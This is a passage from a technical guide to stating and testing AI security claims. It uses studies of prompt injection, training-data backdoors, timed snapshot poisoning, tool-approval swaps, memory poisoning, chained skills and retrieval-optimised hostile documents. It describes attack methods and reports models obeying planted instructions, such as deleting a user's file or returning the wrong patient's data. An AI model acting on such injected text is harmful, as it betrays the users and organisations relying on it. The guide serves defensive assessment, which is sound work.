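The September system card shows how much preparation can matter when the number of live attempts stays the same. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the latest ones. It later built a stronger version by training for longer on more diverse attacks. Both versions had practised on the scenarios in the test, where each made 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios broken at least once in brackets.

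| Model tested | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |

These rates are for models that reason before acting, without Anthropic's probes for detecting injected instructions in tool results. With the probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

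Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and less safe against the stronger one, partly because an older model, Opus 4.8, often answered in their place. Requests went to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flagged them as suspected cyber misuse. In the earlier attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1. This probably also explains why the rate for Opus 5 had been only 0.56% in July, when the test didn't include the switch to Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 is the cleanest comparison because it answered all its own requests in the earlier test, and its rate rose roughly sixtyfold against the stronger attacker.

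Fixed sets of attacks also change. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July. The September figure again includes answers from Opus 4.8, so the new attacks may not account for all of the increase. The rate for Fable 5.1 was lower, at 1.0%.

Comparisons between newer models need the same care, because a buyer who reads only that a model is "more resistant" can't tell which attacker it resisted or for how many attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, as Help Net Security reports,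 but it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Anthropic describes the stronger Shade attacker as a stress test, not a threat to expect in practice. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair, but they mostly concern live attempts and knowledge of the target rather than preparation. An attacker can prepare once, then reuse the result or sell it. Gray Swan could build its benchmark only because some attacks work on several models. A specification can therefore reasonably allow a lot of preparation but few live attempts.

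### What zero successes mean

Anthropic tested Opus 5's browser use in 129 environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and none succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on this result.

Zero successes don't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

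p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 129, the bound is about 2.3%. If the environments are a fair sample, the test result is consistent with an attacker who breaks one environment in 44 within ten attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent cases with no successes.

The number of environments (129) is a safer choice for n than the number of attempts (1,290), which would give a bound of 0.23%. Attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. In the test without safeguards, all the successes came from 11 of the 129 environments.

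The bound also applies only to the attacker tested. In September, Anthropic said it had generated its browser attacks by testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer models. If the July test used the same attacks, nobody had designed them to get past auto mode on Opus 5. A larger n would reduce the uncertainty about these attacks but would not show how well a better attack would do.

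A result of zero successful attacks can also come from a selected group of cases. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 of the stronger Shade attacker's requests, and none of those attacks succeeded, so the formula would give a bound of about 0.1%. However, these requests came from only 40 scenarios and included only those the cyber classifier had let through. The requests the classifier sent to Opus 4.8 might have been more dangerous, so the bound can't be applied to Fable 5.1 without the classifier.

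### Counting planted items

For planted items, the specification should give their number as well as their share of the total. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every model size, about 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

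The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but the attacker didn't need more documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. A seemingly strict limit of 0.001% would allow the attacker about 1,500 documents of the same length. The study tested a simple backdoor, and the result may not hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. Even so, an assessor shouldn't assume that an attacker's fixed number of documents becomes harmless as the data set grows.

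The same problem arises with a search index. If the supplier has three passages in an index of a million, its share is only 0.0003%, but those passages could fill three of the five places in the assistant's context when a buyer asks about the supplier's product. It is more useful to compare the supplier's passages with the others that match the question. The budget should also include the effort of writing passages that match. A share is more informative when the system averages over items. Ten fake reviews can change a star rating based on 20 reviews, but they will hardly affect one based on 20,000.

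### Stating a claim with its budget

Cryptographers put the budget into the security claim itself. They call a scheme (t, q, ε)-secure if, for every attacker A who computes for at most time t and makes at most q queries to the real system,

P(A succeeds) ≤ ε

For example, if guessing is the only way to find a cipher's 128-bit key, an attacker who can test 2⁶⁰ keys finds the right one with probability 2⁻⁶⁸, or about one in 300 billion billion. A larger budget increases ε by an amount anyone can calculate.

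This form suits AI systems because it separates preparation from live attempts. The supplier's practice on a copy counts towards t, and its page edits count towards q. A claim about the purchasing assistant could read: "A supplier that makes at most 50,000 queries to a copy and ten edits to its own page within a month has at most a 2% chance of redirecting an order." The 2% covers the whole month, so each trial in the test has to be a month-long campaign rather than a single edit.

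A claim about every attacker is hard to support. Nasr and colleagues point out that formal security definitions cover all attackers within a computational limit. Cryptographers can often support such a claim by proving that breaking the scheme would require solving a problem they believe to be very hard. Nobody has such a proof for a language model's response to a product page. Testers should therefore name the attacks they tried when they report the result: "We tried three attack methods within this budget, and the best one redirected an order in 4 of 200 simulated months."

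## Fixing when the attacker can act

An attacker who can edit a page at any hour may still be unable to influence the assistant for most of the day, because the assistant reads a stored copy. An assessor can fill in the timing field by drawing a timeline of one attack and marking, at each event, whether the attacker can still change what the assistant will read or can only wait.

In this example, the supplier's listed page is on an online marketplace, where moderators remove false claims roughly six hours after they appear. All the times are invented.

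| Event | Time | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Monday 22:00 | Write the false claim |
| Crawling (the indexer copies the page) | Tuesday 02:00 | Change the text until this moment |
| Indexing (the new index goes live) | Tuesday 03:00 | Wait |
| Review (moderators remove the claim) | Tuesday 04:00 | Post it again, but only for Wednesday's index |
| Buyer's request | Tuesday 10:00 | Wait |
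| Action (the assistant places the order) | Tuesday 10:01 | Wait, then see the order arrive |
| Detection (a colleague notices the odd order) | Tuesday 15:00 | Wait |
| Repair (the next index replaces the passage) | Wednesday 03:00 | Nothing, unless it has posted the claim again |

The claim was public for six hours but stays in the index for 24. After the colleague notices the problem, other buyers can still get the false passage for another 12 hours unless the administrator rebuilds the index early.

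Each entry point needs its own timeline, because the order of events may differ from one to another. An administrator approves an outside company's tool before anyone uses it, whereas the moderators here review the page after the indexer has copied it.

### Knowing the rebuild time

Suppose the supplier doesn't know when the indexer runs and publishes the claim at a random time. The indexer copies it only if the supplier published it in the six hours before the run, so

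P(indexed) = survival time / time between runs = 6 / 24 = 25%

A supplier that knows the indexer runs at 02:00 can publish at 22:00 and be certain that the claim gets in. An estimate accurate to within three hours is also enough, because the supplier can publish three hours before the estimated time and the claim will still be there when the indexer runs. The supplier can get such an estimate from its own server logs.

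The company could run the indexer at a random time each day, which would bring the chance that it copies a single edit back down to 25%. But a supplier that reposts the claim whenever the moderators remove it could cover the whole day with four edits, well within its budget of ten a month. A better defence is to hold each copied page for more than six hours and drop any text that the moderators have removed by then, although buyers would see slightly older offers.

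### Snapshots of training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of timed attack on training data, called frontrunning poisoning. Many developers train language models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the revert keeps the false edit.

When Carlini and colleagues studied it, the English snapshot started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, at almost the same pace each time. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would reach article i:

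tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, and "prev" marks the times from the previous one. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes, although the researchers knew the true times only to within another half hour or so. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get false edits into at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure.

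They proposed the same two defences as in the marketplace example. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so snapshotting the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of them from a single badly timed edit. Holding the snapshot for a day would let editors revert 90% of malicious edits before its release, compared with the 50% they revert within five minutes. Neither defence helps much with rarely read articles or with false text that looks correct to a human editor.

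Researchers have since studied attackers who don't know when a crawler will visit, or whether it will visit at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated false comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training data for language models. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

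0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in the experiment described earlier. The true number may be higher, because the simulation used pages that Common Crawl had already copied and so leaves out comments that a moderator would delete before the crawler arrived.

Unwanted text does get through filtering. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced a junk page made by Nepenthes, a tool directed against AI crawlers, into the public training set FineWeb. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. The crawl had captured 34 Nepenthes pages and only this one was found in FineWeb, which is about what the researchers expected from their estimate that 3% would survive filtering.

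### Changes after approval

In all these attacks, someone checks the content at one time and the system uses it at another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It also occurs when the attacker changes the content after the check.

Carlini and colleagues found such a gap in image datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the images. Anyone who bought an expired web domain could replace its images after the dataset's maintainer had collected them. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images. A maintainer can prevent this by publishing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image. But requiring an exact hash match also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their originals.

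For AI tools, a well-documented case involves the code editor Cursor, which asked programmers to approve each tool in a project's configuration file once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval to the tool's name and not to the command it ran. They showed the attack in a proof of concept:

1. The attacker adds a tool with a harmless command to a shared project.
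2. A colleague opens the project and approves the tool.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the name.
4. Cursor runs the new command every time the colleague opens the project, without asking again.

To exploit this flaw in Cursor, an attacker needs write access to the shared project or to files on the victim's computer, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025). The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Cursor now asks for approval again even if the only change to the configuration is an added space.

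Real attackers have also changed a tool after people began to trust it. In September 2025, someone published a fake email tool in the name of the email company Postmark. According to Postmark, the attacker built trust over 15 versions, then used version 1.0.16 to secretly copy users' emails to an outside server. A timeline from the security company Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so the attacker moved from the first release to copying emails within three days. An assessor who assumed that an attacker must behave well for months would have ruled out this attack.

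Cursor's fix wouldn't necessarily stop such an attack. If the configuration names a package without specifying an exact version, a malicious update can arrive without any change to the configuration. *MCP-38* (2026) warns that current programs using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. The specification should therefore state whether an approval covers the tool's name, description, code and version, and which of these the attacker can change after approval.

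The gap can also last only seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents that operate a web browser. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed on at least one of three types of change, which involved the page's layout, its data or an expiring step such as a one-time password. Checking the page again just before each action shortened the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

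*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) shortened the time between two tool calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds by combining them into one operation. For the purchasing assistant, the time between reading a price and ordering can be as long as a day. A supplier could show the indexer a low price and raise it in the morning. To prevent this, the ordering system would have to check the current price before accepting the order.

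### A document that acts in a later session

Memory can extend an attack beyond the session in which the assistant reads the hostile text. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controls one document but can't access the assistant's memory and isn't present in later sessions. When the user asks the assistant to work on the document, it saves a false note about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. In a later session, the assistant retrieves the note and acts on it.

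The researchers paired documents with 700 false notes, 500 meant to change the assistant's conversation and 200 meant to change its actions. One language model wrote the attack text, and another criticised failed attempts, until they had a template that worked across many documents. The test covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among these models.

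| Stage | Notes about conversation | Notes about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model saves the false note | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| System retrieves it for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Model acts on it after retrieval (related request) | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Whole attack, related request | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Whole attack, unrelated request | 0–1.0% | 0–5.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to plant notes in, saving only 6.5% of the notes about actions. But once such a note was in memory and the system retrieved it for a related request, the model acted on it 60% of the time. For these later stages, the researchers added the notes to memory themselves to test every model on the same number of notes.

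Multiplying the separate rates can overstate how often the whole attack succeeds. For GPT-5.4 and notes about actions, the product is about 79%, but no model exceeded 66% in the combined results. A claim about the whole attack should therefore use a rate measured for the whole attack.

The low rates for unrelated requests show how much the attacker depends on what the user asks later. If the purchasing assistant saved a note that the company prefers a certain printer paper supplier, the note might do nothing until someone needed paper three weeks later. By then, the supplier could have corrected its page, and the nightly indexing would have replaced the false passage. Cleaning the index leaves the note in place, so the timeline needs a separate repair event for memory.

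### Parts placed at different times

Some attacks need several planted items. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) split attacks across skills, which are packages of working instructions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some files and wants to keep the originals. Following one skill, the agent records that the summary is finished and that a source file is approved for deletion. Following a later skill, it acts on that record and deletes the file.

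Across six models and four types of unwanted action, the attacks succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%). On GPT-5.4, the rate was 84.3% for the full chain, 17.4% when the researchers merged the same instructions into one skill, and 3.5% when a single skill openly stated the unwanted goal. The merged version also kept its intermediate results in the model's context instead of a file, so splitting the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

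Each of these attacks used four or five packages, and the tests began with all of them available to the agent. The 74.2% figure therefore doesn't account for the chance that a user installs every package. If users had an independent 50% chance of installing each of four packages, about 6% would have all four.

The specification should state when the attacker can place each part of a chained attack, because the attack works only while all the parts are in place. It should also state whether anyone reviews the parts together. An administrator who approves one skill in March and another in June might find nothing wrong with either, even if the two are harmful together. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work that found harmful combinations among skills that had each passed a security scanner.

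### Who moves last

The timeline should also show whether the attacker can revise the attack after seeing the defence. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false notes about conversation when its system prompt had been optimised to resist their attack, and 64.6% after they adapted the attack to that prompt.

Revision can also make an attack less effective, as it did against Progent. Against a simpler defence on GPT-5.4, revision lowered the success rate for planting notes about actions from 83.5% to 56.0%. Here too, the assessor should report the higher rate.

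Dong and colleagues tested their defence only against unchanged attacks. The defence told the agent to check files produced under a skill against the user's original request. It lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 84.3% to 59.1%, but it also lowered the share of checks passed on ordinary tasks from 86.7% to 56.3%. The 59.1% applies to an attacker who had to finish the attack before the defence existed. An attacker who could revise the attack might well do better, given how adaptive attackers did against the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study.

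The defender may also act during the attack. If the purchasing company reviews its orders every Friday and can drop a supplier from the next index, a supplier that starts on Friday night has about a week before the next review. The specification should state how quickly the company can respond and whether the attacker can then try again, perhaps under another name. If the test doesn't simulate this response, the assessor can't assume it would lower the measured rate.

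### When a result expires

A test result applies to the system as it was during the test, so it is better to list the changes that would make the result out of date than to have it expire after a fixed period. A one-year limit, for example, makes little sense for an assistant whose index changes every night.

| Change | What it may affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Whether the model believes or obeys the attacker's text | All attack tests |
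| New system policy or tool permissions | What the assistant prefers and may do | Tests of the affected tasks |
| New pages in the index | Whether the attacker's passage is among the best matches | Retrieval tests |
| New ranking method or passage length | Which text reaches the model | Retrieval tests, then attack tests with the new passages |
| New indexing or review schedule | How long the attacker's text has to survive | The timing calculation |
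| New memory system or document format | Which notes the assistant saves, and how it treats outside text | All tests that use memory or documents |

A result may not hold under a different setup, even with the same model. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved almost all the false notes under a setup modelled on OpenAI's. It saved fewer under setups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's, which handled documents and memory differently.

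Repeating the retrieval tests every night would be impractical for most companies, but they could test on indexes from several days and report the range of results. If the supplier's passage reaches the model only on some days, a single day's result could be badly wrong in either direction.

The company also needs a date for the next test even if it changes nothing, because attackers keep improving, as Gray Swan's did.

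## Showing that the attacker can reach the tested state

Suppose a tester opens the purchasing assistant's memory store with an administrator's login and adds a note saying that the company prefers a certain supplier. The next buyer asks for printer paper, and the assistant orders it from that supplier. The tester then reports that a supplier can redirect orders by planting a false note in memory.

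The test doesn't support that claim, because the tester placed the note using rights that no supplier has. It shows only what the assistant does once the note is there. Testers make the same mistake when they insert a passage directly into the search index or type a hostile sentence into the system policy, and then attribute the resulting harm to an outsider.

In a seeded test, the tester places the payload using rights the attacker may not have. An end-to-end test starts from the attacker's own position and ends at the harmful effect. A seeded test does not establish reachability, which is whether the specified attacker can produce the state the tester set up using only the attacker's own rights.

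An attacker who can write to a store may be unable to produce what the tester put there. For example, a tester might paste a 500-word passage into the index that contains hidden text and carries a competitor's name. The indexer in the running example would have split that passage, dropped the hidden text and attached the supplier's own name.

### The four stages

An attack through stored content has to get through four stages:

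1. Write: the system accepts the attacker's text and stores it.
2. Retrieval: the assistant brings the text into its context during someone's task.
3. Action: the model does what the attacker wants, such as proposing an order.
4. Effect: the action goes through, and the harm occurs.

With W, R, A and E for success at each stage, the end-to-end probability is

P(success) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(A | W, R) × P(E | W, R, A)

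The earlier formula for the supplier's product page had no factor for the write stage, because nobody has to approve the supplier's edits. For the memory note, that factor is the main unknown. For a sentence in the system policy, it is zero unless someone finds a way for the supplier to get text into the console.

Here is an invented example. A tester places a false passage directly in the assistant's context for 100 buyers' questions, and in 80 cases a wrong order goes through. The action and effect stages together therefore have a success rate of 80%. The tester then puts the same passage on a test supplier's page and waits for the nightly indexing. The assistant doesn't retrieve the passage for any of the 100 questions, so the end-to-end estimate is

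1 × 0 × 0.8 = 0

By the rule for zero successes, the true retrieval rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would make the end-to-end rate about 2.4%. Now suppose the supplier rewrites the start of the passage so that it matches what buyers ask, and the assistant retrieves it for 90 of the 100 questions. The estimate becomes

1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

as long as the new opening doesn't change how the model reacts to the rest. The seeded result was 80% throughout, although the risk went from almost nothing to very high.

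The factors have to be conditional on the earlier stages, which is easy to get wrong when different tests supply them. Suppose that for half of the buyers' questions, the assistant always retrieves the passage, but the passage misleads the model only 20% of the time. For the other half, the assistant retrieves it in 10% of cases, and it then misleads the model 90% of the time. The average retrieval rate is 55%, and a seeded test over all the questions would also give 55%. Multiplying these averages gives 30%, but the true rate is

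½ × 1 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 14.5%

To avoid this error, a tester can multiply the rates for each type of question before averaging, or simply run the whole path.

### Getting a document retrieved

Optimising a hostile document can realistically raise its retrieval rate from 0 to 90%. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a search system returns such a document before and after optimisation in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They used 11 public collections on subjects such as finance, medicine and science, each with between about 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one document and checked whether it was among the five best matches.

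The document contained an instruction for the model to answer "Yes" to every question. Without any optimisation, the search never returned it in any of the 11 collections. This is to be expected because the instruction is unrelated to the questions, and each collection contains documents relevant to them.

The search ranked documents by how closely their vectors, the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces, pointed in the same direction as the question's vector. Chang and colleagues added a short prefix to the hostile document to bring the two vectors closer together. Formally, the attacker looks for the prefix x that maximises

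f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x ∥ D))

where E is the embedding model, q is the question, D is the hostile instruction, and ∥ here means that one text follows the other. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

The attacker only needs to send text to the embedding model and receive vectors, without access to its internals. Each round, a program generates 5,000 random prefixes, keeps the best-scoring 20%, and makes their tokens more likely in the next round. After 30 rounds, it returns the best prefix it has found.

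Prefixes of five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval on seven of the 11 collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but prefixes of about 15 tokens typically brought the retrieval rate above 80%. A simpler method, copying the question in front of the instruction, achieved only about 20% on ArguAna.

Finding one prefix took up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model and cost as little as $0.21 per target question. The supplier's specification allows 50,000 queries to a copy, but that limit applies to runs of the whole assistant, which cost far more than embedding calls. At $0.21 per question, the supplier's $2,000 would pay for prefixes for more than 9,000 questions. The budget therefore needs a separate line for embedding calls.

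The size of the collection made no visible difference, and how well the genuine documents matched the question mattered more. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document's similarity to the question averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. The supplier would therefore find it harder to get a passage retrieved for printer paper, which many suppliers describe in detail, than for an unusual spare part. An assessor can check how well the genuine documents match without writing an attack, by looking at the fifth passage's similarity score for typical questions.

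### What the attacker has to know

Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target question and can query the embedding model that the system uses. The first assumption can be relaxed somewhat, because retrieval fell by less than 10% on most collections when they reworded the questions after the attacker had optimised the prefix.

The embedding model matters more. The researchers compared eight embedding models on one collection of financial questions. The attack nearly always worked on each model when the attacker had optimised the prefix on that same model, but it transferred unevenly to others. Prefixes optimised on a small Qwen model got the document retrieved in only 10% of cases on OpenAI's model. Prefixes optimised on OpenAI's model worked in 74% of cases on average, and in more than 60% on seven of the eight models. The supplier doesn't know which model ranks the passages,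 so its chances depend heavily on which one it guesses.

The prefix's position can matter too. On OpenAI's model, a prefix that achieved 80% at the start of the text dropped to almost zero at position 20. Most of the other models were much less sensitive to position. The supplier doesn't know where the indexer splits the page, so it can't be sure that its prefix will start a passage. A tester who pastes in the whole passage would miss this difficulty.

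Chang and colleagues tested only search by embeddings. They acknowledge that the attack might be weaker against systems that also match keywords or that use a second model to reorder the results.

They also ran the attack on email assistants that searched a real archive, with ten questions and one hostile email per question. Their results for one goal, getting the assistant to send out a phishing link, can be used to check the stage product. The emails in this table simply copied the question in front of the instruction.

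| Model | Seeded test | Retrieval | Product | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 56% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 63% | 55% | 51% |

The products differ from the measured rates by no more than the variation between runs. With an optimised prefix, retrieval rose to 100% for both models, and the end-to-end rates rose to 66% and 64%.

### Retrieved but ignored

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used simple ways to make planted pages easier to find, such as repeating the question's main terms in the title. In a collection of about 5,200 scientific abstracts, these pages reached the top ten in 94% of cases with a standard keyword search and 92% with a hybrid system. Keyword matching alone therefore doesn't keep hostile pages out, although a high retrieval rate doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

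The researchers then took 104 cases in which the page had reached the top five and gave the results to two small models. They confirmed no cases in which a model carried out the planted instruction, although four cases in each run were unclear. Counting retrieval as success would have produced a success rate above 90%, even though the attack apparently never worked.

This doesn't show that the two models are safe, because the instructions were a fixed set from another benchmark and may understate what a better attacker could get a model to do. The unoptimised documents in Chang and colleagues' study similarly understated what a better attacker could get retrieved.

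Zhou and colleagues also tested a filter that removes suspicious pages from the search results. For keyword search, it reduced the share of planted pages reaching the top ten from 94% to 16%. Since no attack had succeeded without the filter, the test couldn't show whether the filter prevents harm, and they don't claim it does.

### Who can write to memory

"Memory poisoning" covers attackers with very different access rights. AgentPoison (2024) assumes that the attacker can place entries directly in an agent's memory or document collection. MINJA ("memory injection attack") assumes an ordinary user who can only send requests, which lead the agent to write a misleading record itself. If users share one memory, the agent may retrieve that record when someone else asks a similar question.

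A success rate for AgentPoison is therefore conditional on the write stage succeeding, while one for MINJA includes that stage. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, consider MINJA the more threatening of the two because any regular user could carry it out. They report that its developers injected the malicious record in over 95% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in over 70% on most datasets.

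They suspected that these rates depended on the memory being almost empty, so they repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about patients' records. The attack tries to make the agent return one patient's data when a clinician asks about another. They ran it with an empty memory and again with six genuine records already in place, two of them about the patient in question.

| Model | Memory at the start | Injection succeeded | Wrong patient's data returned |
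|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six genuine records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six genuine records | 99.95% | 0% |

The attack seems to have failed at different stages for the two models. Sunil and colleagues think that for GPT-4o-mini, genuine records about the same patient displaced the malicious ones from the three records the agent retrieves. For Llama, the injection still succeeded, but the model followed the correct examples in memory.

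The retest used one pair of patients and one question. The figures of 26.67% and 6.67% would fit 4 and 1 out of 15 runs, so the sample may also have been small. Even so, an empty memory is an easy setting for the attacker, and few systems that have been in use for a while would have one.

The supplier can't use MINJA, because it can't send requests to the purchasing assistant. A buyer could, if buyers share a memory. The supplier has to get the assistant to save something from a page it reads, and Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four channels through which agents write to memory:

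- Explicit instruction: a text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- Standing policy: the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model decides that the attacker's text qualifies.
- Compaction: the agent summarises a long session to save space, and the attacker's text survives in the summary.
- Experience: after finishing a task, the agent saves the steps as a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker introduced.

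An assessor should find out which of these channels a product has before assuming that outside text can reach its memory. OpenClaw, for example, doesn't have the fourth, while Hermes, another open agent system, has all four.

Dash and colleagues tested six types of attack on these two agents, both running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. Their attacker can't read or edit memory, change the system prompt or speak as the user. They measured how often the agent saved the malicious content and, when it did, how often that content influenced its answer to a related request in a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives how often an attack succeeded at both steps.

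| Type of attack | OpenClaw: saved × influenced later | Hermes: saved × influenced later |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% × 44.2% = 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% = 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% × 13.8% = 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% = 70.5% |
| Repetition, so that the text survives compaction | 45.1% × 11.3% = 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% = 59.5% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% × 5.9% = 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% = 27.2% |
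| Invented record of an earlier success | 31.7% × 11.7% = 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% = 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Channel not available | 58.3% × 61.7% = 36.0% |

Measuring only the write stage would rank the attacks incorrectly. On OpenClaw, repetition got content into memory more than twice as often as a direct command, but the command had a higher combined rate. The agents also retrieve memory differently. Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a saved note is always in the context. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

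Even these tests skip part of the attacker's path to the agent. For email, chat messages and web pages, Dash and colleagues placed the malicious content next to the user's request and labeled it as outside data, so the agent didn't have to find or open it. The combined rates therefore apply to cases where the attacker's text has already reached the agent and the user later asks about a related subject.

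### The tester's access and the attacker's

Researchers often give their attacker access that a real one might lack. This does no harm if they state the assumption and readers notice it. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) plant one false document per question, written as if new evidence had overturned the accepted answer. Across three collections and four models, the system gave the attacker's answer in 61% to 91% of cases. The attacker can add documents to the collection but can't change existing ones. The researchers state that whether a particular system would grant this write access is outside the scope of their evaluation.

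An assessor who cites the 91% for the purchasing assistant therefore has to show separately that the attacker can add a document. This is easy for a supplier whose page is on the administrator's list, but not for a stranger, whose page the indexer would never visit.

Retrieval was also easier for the attacker than it would be in a full-sized system. For the main tests on Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million documents, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages. The attacker planted one document for each of the 100 questions, so planted documents made up nearly half of the index. The attack worked least often (61% to 63%) on MS MARCO, where the index held about 9,100 genuine passages. Competition from more genuine passages may be part of the reason, although the collections also differ in other ways.

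A benchmark can also give the attack access to information. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, test attacks that leave most of a correct answer intact but change one detail. For instance, an assistant might write the workshop announcement that the user asked for, but with a starting time of 11 a.m. instead of 10. The researchers distinguish three roles:

- The benchmark's builder can use the complete task, including the reference answer and the tools for scoring.
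- The program that writes the attacks receives the user's request, the relevant documents and a correct answer. For agent tasks, it also receives the tool descriptions and some information about the starting state.
- The attacker in the threat model can only insert text at designated places. They can't edit or delete the original content, and they have no direct access to the agent's tools.

The attacker's write access is narrow, but the text they insert comes from a program that was given the right answer. The resulting rates apply to an attacker with that knowledge, such as a colleague who knows what the user is working on, and could be too high for the supplier.

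The benchmark is still a good check on reassuring results. With three attempts allowed per case, attacks with the usual unrelated goals succeeded in only 3.2% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but attacks that aimed for a slightly wrong answer succeeded in 36.7%. A tester who tried only the first kind would have badly underestimated the model's weakness at the action stage.

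### What seeded tests are good for

A seeded test is the right way to isolate a stage. If a company wants to know whether a new model is easier to mislead than the old one, it should give both models the same passage in the same place. An end-to-end test would mix the models' behaviour with the search system's, and might need thousands of runs to collect enough cases where retrieval worked. Seeded tests also show what would happen if a route that is closed today opened later, for instance because the company let suppliers message the assistant.

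They can also set an upper limit on end-to-end success. Since no probability exceeds 1,

P(success) = P(W, R) × P(A, E | W, R) ≤ P(A, E | W, R)

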